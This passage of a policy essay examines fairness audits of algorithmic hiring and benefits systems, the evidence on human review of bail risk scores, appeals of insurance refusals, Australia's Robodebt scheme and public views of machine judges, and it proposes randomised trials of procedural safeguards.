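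In the first six months, only nineteen audits appeared. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city had enforced the law. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, the city's consumer protection agency had found one potential breach among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed that they used AI nor published an audit, according to the comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The agency has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

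*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. For tools that give candidates a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio is 100 per cent. If the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only ten people, no woman gets an interview.

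### A fixed limit or a documented choice

The case for a fixed limit is that suppliers will otherwise choose the measure that makes their product look fairest. Northpointe and ProPublica drew opposite conclusions from the same counts. If the law names the measure and the limit, nobody can pick them after seeing the results, buyers can compare products, and a regulator with few staff has one figure to check.

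The case for letting an agency choose a measure and document its reasons is that different decisions harm different people. A fraud flag harms honest people who face an investigation, so false positives matter most. When a high risk score brings extra support, the people the tool misses lose out. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates make sense for jobs or university places but are hard to justify for predicting reoffending. A developer can also meet a limit on the gap between groups in harmful ways. It could set a separate cut-off for each race, which US courts would probably treat as intentional discrimination. It could also make the benefits system perfectly equal by wrongly refusing half the people in every group, so any limit on the gap needs a limit on the error rate as well.

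Teodorescu and colleagues propose a compromise, with yearly self-audits on a public platform that displays several standard measures, and a certificate from a standards body. The user would choose the criteria that suit the application. It would be simpler to require four counts for each group: people rightly refused, wrongly refused, rightly paid and wrongly paid. Anyone could calculate all the measures above from these counts. The agency would still choose which measure to limit, but it would have to publish the limit and its reasons before the test.

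A sample can't prove that a system treats groups equally. If specialists rechecked 500 entitled claimants from each of two groups and found that the system had wrongly refused 5 per cent of both, the true error rates could still differ by nearly three percentage points in either direction. Small groups are harder to test. Seven characteristics with two categories each make 128 combinations, so a sample of 1,000 files would contain an average of fewer than eight people per combination. A certificate should therefore name the groups it covers and the largest gap the test could have missed.

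We can't tell from New York which approach works better, because its law sets no limit and many employers seem to have ignored it. A regulator could find out by collecting the four counts from a hundred or so systems and checking whether each would pass under each measure. If the measures nearly always agreed, as they do about the seasonal workers, little would be lost by using a single fixed limit, and it would be much easier to enforce. If they often disagreed, a fixed limit would regularly fail good systems or pass bad ones, and a documented choice would be better.

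The regulator should also record what suppliers do after failing. If most of them find and correct a real mistake, such as the harvest-pay rule, that supports having a limit. If they mostly adjust cut-offs until the ratio passes, the limit is improving the figures but not the decisions.

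## Do hearings, explanations and human review protect people in practice?

A regulator who learns that a system wrongly refuses half of all seasonal workers can make the supplier correct it, but a fruit picker refused last week still has no money. She has to rely on an official who checks the draft decision, a letter that explains it, a hearing or an appeal. Defenders of fair procedure claim that these safeguards reduce mistakes, which researchers can test. They also make the moral claim that the state owes people these safeguards even if the system rarely makes mistakes.

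### Judges who see a risk score

The most careful evidence on human review comes from American bail decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at a hearing soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature or require cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal record to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a crime, and a local formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge was free to ignore. Whether the judge saw the recommendation depended on the case number, which court staff assigned as cases arrived, so it was effectively random, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020).

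*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed the first 1,891 cases. A similar trial took place in four Utah counties, where judges decide from paper files without hearing from anyone. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from that trial.

| Share of all cases | Wisconsin, without score | Wisconsin, with score | Utah, without score | Utah, with score |
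|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |

Seeing the tool's recommendation raised judges' agreement with it by about six percentage points in both places, so it influenced their decisions but did not determine them. Utah judges who saw the score still set cash bail in 72 per cent of the cases where the tool recommended release.

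Whether judges agree with a score doesn't show who was right, and, as in the New York bail study, the record doesn't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Randomly assigning cases to judges with or without the score partly fills this gap. Suppose judges without the score release 700 of 1,000 people, of whom 560 stay out of trouble and 140 don't. Judges with the score also release 700 of 1,000, of whom 580 stay out of trouble and 120 don't. Because the groups were formed at random, about the same number of people in each would have stayed out of trouble if released, although nobody knows that number. The judges with the score released 20 more of these people, so 20 fewer faced unnecessary bail. They also released 20 fewer people who went on to cause trouble. The score therefore prevented 40 mistakes per 1,000 cases.

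In the real Wisconsin data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing judges the score did not significantly change their error rate. They could only estimate a range for how the score would have done alone, but that was enough to conclude that following the score alone would have meant bail for more people who would have behaved than the judges' decisions did. Llama 3, an older language model, had the same fault. Keeping a human in charge did protect defendants from the tool's harshness. But the judges did about as well without seeing the score, so the protection came from having a judge decide the case, not from any skill at spotting the tool's mistakes.

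In Utah the score made judges more lenient, and whether that was an improvement depends on how one weighs the harms involved. Imai and colleagues tried different weights for a new crime, for cash bail itself and for the regret of having set bail for someone who would have behaved anyway. The more harm they attributed to cash bail, the more clearly decisions made with the score were better than those made without it. With other weights, judges did better alone or neither was clearly better.

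### Reviewers who check a finished draft

A judge at a bail hearing decides the case and treats the risk score as one more fact. An official reviewing an automated refusal can approve it with a click but has to make an argument to overturn it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They corrected its mistakes less often if correcting took extra effort or if they had a favorable view of AI.

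Experts may be less prone than other reviewers to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who judged matters such as whether a criminal would reoffend and had little reason to try hard. All four that found no bias had experts doing tasks from their own jobs. Benefits officials are experts too, but one with a long queue of drafts to clear also has some incentive not to check each one carefully.

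Expertise also didn't help in the largest of the recent experiments on discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make decisions with advice from an AI system that was either designed to be fair or discriminatory. The professionals followed both systems equally often, so their oversight did not filter out the bad advice. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the European Commission's research group behind the study, reported that they largely ignored the advice, and did so in line with their own prejudices about matters such as nationality. The fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025).

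Some reviewers decide more fairly when they are warned about an AI's possible bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 people with no legal training, who decided invented parole cases. Each criminal record appeared in versions for Black and white men and women, so any difference in how participants treated the groups was bias. Participants decided some cases alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. With the chart, they showed less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone. The gain over recommendations without a chart was marginal, partly because the researchers had already balanced the recommendations across groups.

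The researchers generated those charts with random numbers, so the charts didn't describe any real model. The warning apparently worked by making people more careful in general. That could help in a benefits office, but the experiment can't show whether officials would spot a particular fault, such as the harvest-pay mistake.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to justify faulty tools. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it. The later studies are more mixed, since experts sometimes resist bad advice, but they support his demand for evidence. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight without specifying what share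 of errors the overseers must catch.

An agency could cheaply test whether its officials catch mistakes in automated draft decisions. Airports test the staff who watch X-ray screens by inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags. A benefits agency could likewise add draft decisions with known mistakes to officials' queues, count how many they caught, and stop each planted refusal before it reached anyone.

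### Who appeals

Another weakness of review after a decision is that somebody usually has to ask for it. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US health programme for older people, insurers often require approval before treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the American health policy organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Appeals therefore at least partly reversed about 9 per cent of all refusals, or some 380,000. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the figures don't separate these from requests reviewed by people.

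Nobody rechecked the other 3.6 million refusals. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so the share of mistakes among the rest was probably lower than four in five. Some refusals were reversed because the first request lacked a document, not because the insurer misjudged it. But even if only one in ten of the unappealed refusals was wrong, appeals caught about half of all the mistakes. If one in four was wrong, they caught less than a third.

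How often appeals succeed varies by type of insurance. According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which covers large insurers in 2025, 67 per cent of appealed refusals were overturned in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47 per cent in Medicaid plans and 43 per cent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. One difference is that when a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Government inspectors have suggested that this prompts those insurers to consider the original appeal more carefully. This may explain the higher rate, although the three markets differ in other ways. It suggests that automatic review may protect patients more than review they have to request.

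Benefits claimants probably find it harder to appeal than doctors do. Landau and colleagues point out that many can't afford a lawyer, that free legal services can take few extra cases, and that the paperwork takes time away from work or children. If 11.5 per cent of the 5,000 wrongly refused claimants in the invented benefits case appealed, and all of them won, the agency would correct 575 mistakes. Replacing the officials with the system prevented 3,000. Someone who puts performance first can fairly say that a right of appeal protects few people if few use it, and that the agency should spend its money on making fewer mistakes.

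But 345 of those 575 appeals would come from seasonal workers, assuming they appealed as often as everyone else, and nearly all would make the same complaint about harvest pay. An official who read them together could spot the faulty rule within weeks, and correcting it would help all 3,000. Appeals may help more by revealing such errors than by correcting individual decisions. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor the number and nature of challenges because a high rate may indicate flaws in the system, though this works only if the agency wants to find them.

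### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. Software compared the annual income on people's tax records with the income they had reported each fortnight when they claimed benefits. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply other proof, the software spread the annual figure evenly across the year. For example, someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose her job and claim benefits. The software would treat her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported no pay, and the government would demand money back.

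Throughout the scheme, people could send in payslips, ask the department to reconsider, and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, began ruling that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal against his rulings, but it went on averaging other people's income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people who received demands couldn't cite them.

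The government abandoned the method only in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

The tribunal reached the right answer more than two years before the scheme ended, so better hearings would not have been enough. The appeals failed as a safeguard because each one settled a single debt, nobody else could read the ruling, and the person accused had to find old payslips. A rule requiring an agency to appeal any ruling that its method is unlawful, or else stop using the method, would have dealt with the main problem.

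Robodebt does not support relying on performance tests instead of hearings and review, at least if the agency runs the tests. Comparing a few hundred of the debts with payslips would have been easy, but a department that ignored a tribunal's view of its method might well have ignored a bad test result too, since the scheme was supposed to save money. Whether a tribunal or a tester does the checking, it needs the power to stop the system for everybody.

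### What people think of a machine judge

The claim that the state owes people a hearing is a moral one, but researchers can measure what people think is fair. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked large samples of Americans to read about a man who lost his case. Depending on the version, he was refused a refund for a camera, denied bail, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The versions also varied whether the judge was a person or an algorithm (both described as highly competent), whether the man had a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to follow, like a flowchart, or too complex to explain. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

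| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,710 | 5,086 |
| Cases | Refund, bail or sentencing | Bail |
| Advantage of a human judge over an algorithm | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Advantage of a hearing over none | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Advantage of an understandable decision over an opaque one | 0.31 | 0.30 |

In the second experiment, people rated an algorithm that offered a hearing and an understandable decision about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. But human judges gained about as much from offering both as the algorithm did, so people still rated them as fairer when the procedure was the same. Safeguards can close this gap only where an algorithm replaces a person who offered less. That is realistic in some benefits offices, but not in the invented one, whose officials telephone every claimant before refusing a claim.

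Chen and colleagues also estimated why people preferred human judges. Beliefs about accuracy explained about 29 per cent of the gap, and beliefs about how thoroughly the judge considered the facts explained 27 per cent. The feeling that the man had a chance to voice his arguments explained only 2 per cent. These estimates rest on strong assumptions, because the researchers couldn't assign people's beliefs at random. If they are roughly right, many people object to machine judges because they expect mistakes, and evidence of accuracy might win them over.

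The second experiment replicated the first with a larger sample, and others have since found something similar. *Fair governance with humans and machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) used short stories about policing, school admissions and where to settle refugees. Participants rated fully automated decisions least fair. They rated decisions fairest when a machine made a prediction and a person was heavily involved, and considered these fairer than decisions by people alone. However, human reviewers often fail to catch bad advice, so it is uncertain how well this arrangement protects people.

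### Legitimacy and acceptance

A decision is legitimate if the person who lost has good reason to treat it as binding, and accepted if they go along with it. People can accept an illegitimate decision, as 381,000 Australians did when they paid money that the government had no right to collect. Fairness ratings measure something close to acceptance. Chen's participants knew only that a hearing had taken place, so they would presumably have given the same rating if the software had discarded the transcript. The researchers acknowledge this problem. A government could raise its ratings by holding long hearings that never changed a result, or by sending out soothing but false explanations.

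Ratings still have some bearing on legitimacy. People who have thought carefully about a procedure and know how it works may be right about what makes it fair, and philosophers test their theories against such judgments. Researchers could make the ratings better evidence by telling participants how often the system is wrong and how often a hearing changes the outcome, then asking again. If participants no longer wanted a hearing once they learned that it never changed the outcome, they had valued it for its influence on the outcome. If they still wanted one, that would modestly support the view that a hearing matters in itself.

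Governments also have a practical reason to want their procedures to seem fair. Research that Chen and colleagues cite has found that people are more likely to obey the law if they think its procedures are fair. But that reason applies equally to a fair system and to one that only seems fair, so it can't help anyone tell them apart.

### What an average cannot answer

Suppose the fruit picker asks the agency why it refused her, and it replies that its system makes 3,000 fewer mistakes a year than its officials did. This is true and a good reason to use the system, but it doesn't explain why she was refused. She met the legal conditions for the benefit, so the agency owed it to her, not just a better chance of getting it. On the procedural view, only someone who looks at her case can give her a proper answer, however accurate the system is on average.

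People who care most about performance can reasonably reply that the claimants whom officials would have wrongly refused had the same right to the money. Nobody hears from these claimants, because they can't complain about a mistake the system never made.

This settles the matter only if the agency has to choose between them and the fruit picker. It could use the system and also consider what each person says before refusing them. In the earlier example, doing so corrected seasonal workers' refusals at a cost of $67 each. A conflict arises when a safeguard makes decisions worse, for instance when officials override correct drafts more often than wrong ones, or when it uses money that would prevent more mistakes elsewhere.

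### Testing the safeguards

No trial has yet compared these safeguards on automated benefit refusals, but an agency could run one. Every claimant would keep the protection the law already requires, and chance would decide who got more:

1. The first group would get the usual refusal letter, with reasons and a right of appeal.
2. The second would get the system's provisional reasons in plain language and two weeks to reply before any refusal took effect.
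3. The third would have an official check the draft refusal and telephone them if anything was unclear.
4. The fourth would get an automatic review by an independent body, without having to ask.

Six months later, specialists would re-decide a random sample of cases from each group, including those of people who never replied or appealed. The main measure would be the share of refusals that were wrong and still uncorrected. If that share was 25 per cent in the first group, the agency would need about 1,100 cases per group to be reasonably sure of detecting a fall to 20 per cent. At half an hour a case, this would take the specialists about 2,200 hours. They should also count the correct refusals that each safeguard reversed, because a sympathetic reviewer can pay people who aren't entitled. Sampling extra cases from seasonal workers would show whether the safeguards reached the people who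 needed them most.

Such a trial could settle whether safeguards reduce mistakes in that agency, but not whether people should have them regardless. If a chance to reply corrected nothing, people who accepted that result could still disagree about whether to keep it. Someone who values hearings only for their accuracy would drop it, while someone who thinks the state must listen to a person before refusing them would keep it.

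Both sides could use the trial to learn how much it costs to hear people before stopping their payments. In the earlier example, reading the replies cost little, and most of the expense was payments to ineligible people while they waited. A legislature that thought everyone deserved a chance to reply, but couldn't afford to keep paying during the wait, could let the payments stop first and hear people within days.
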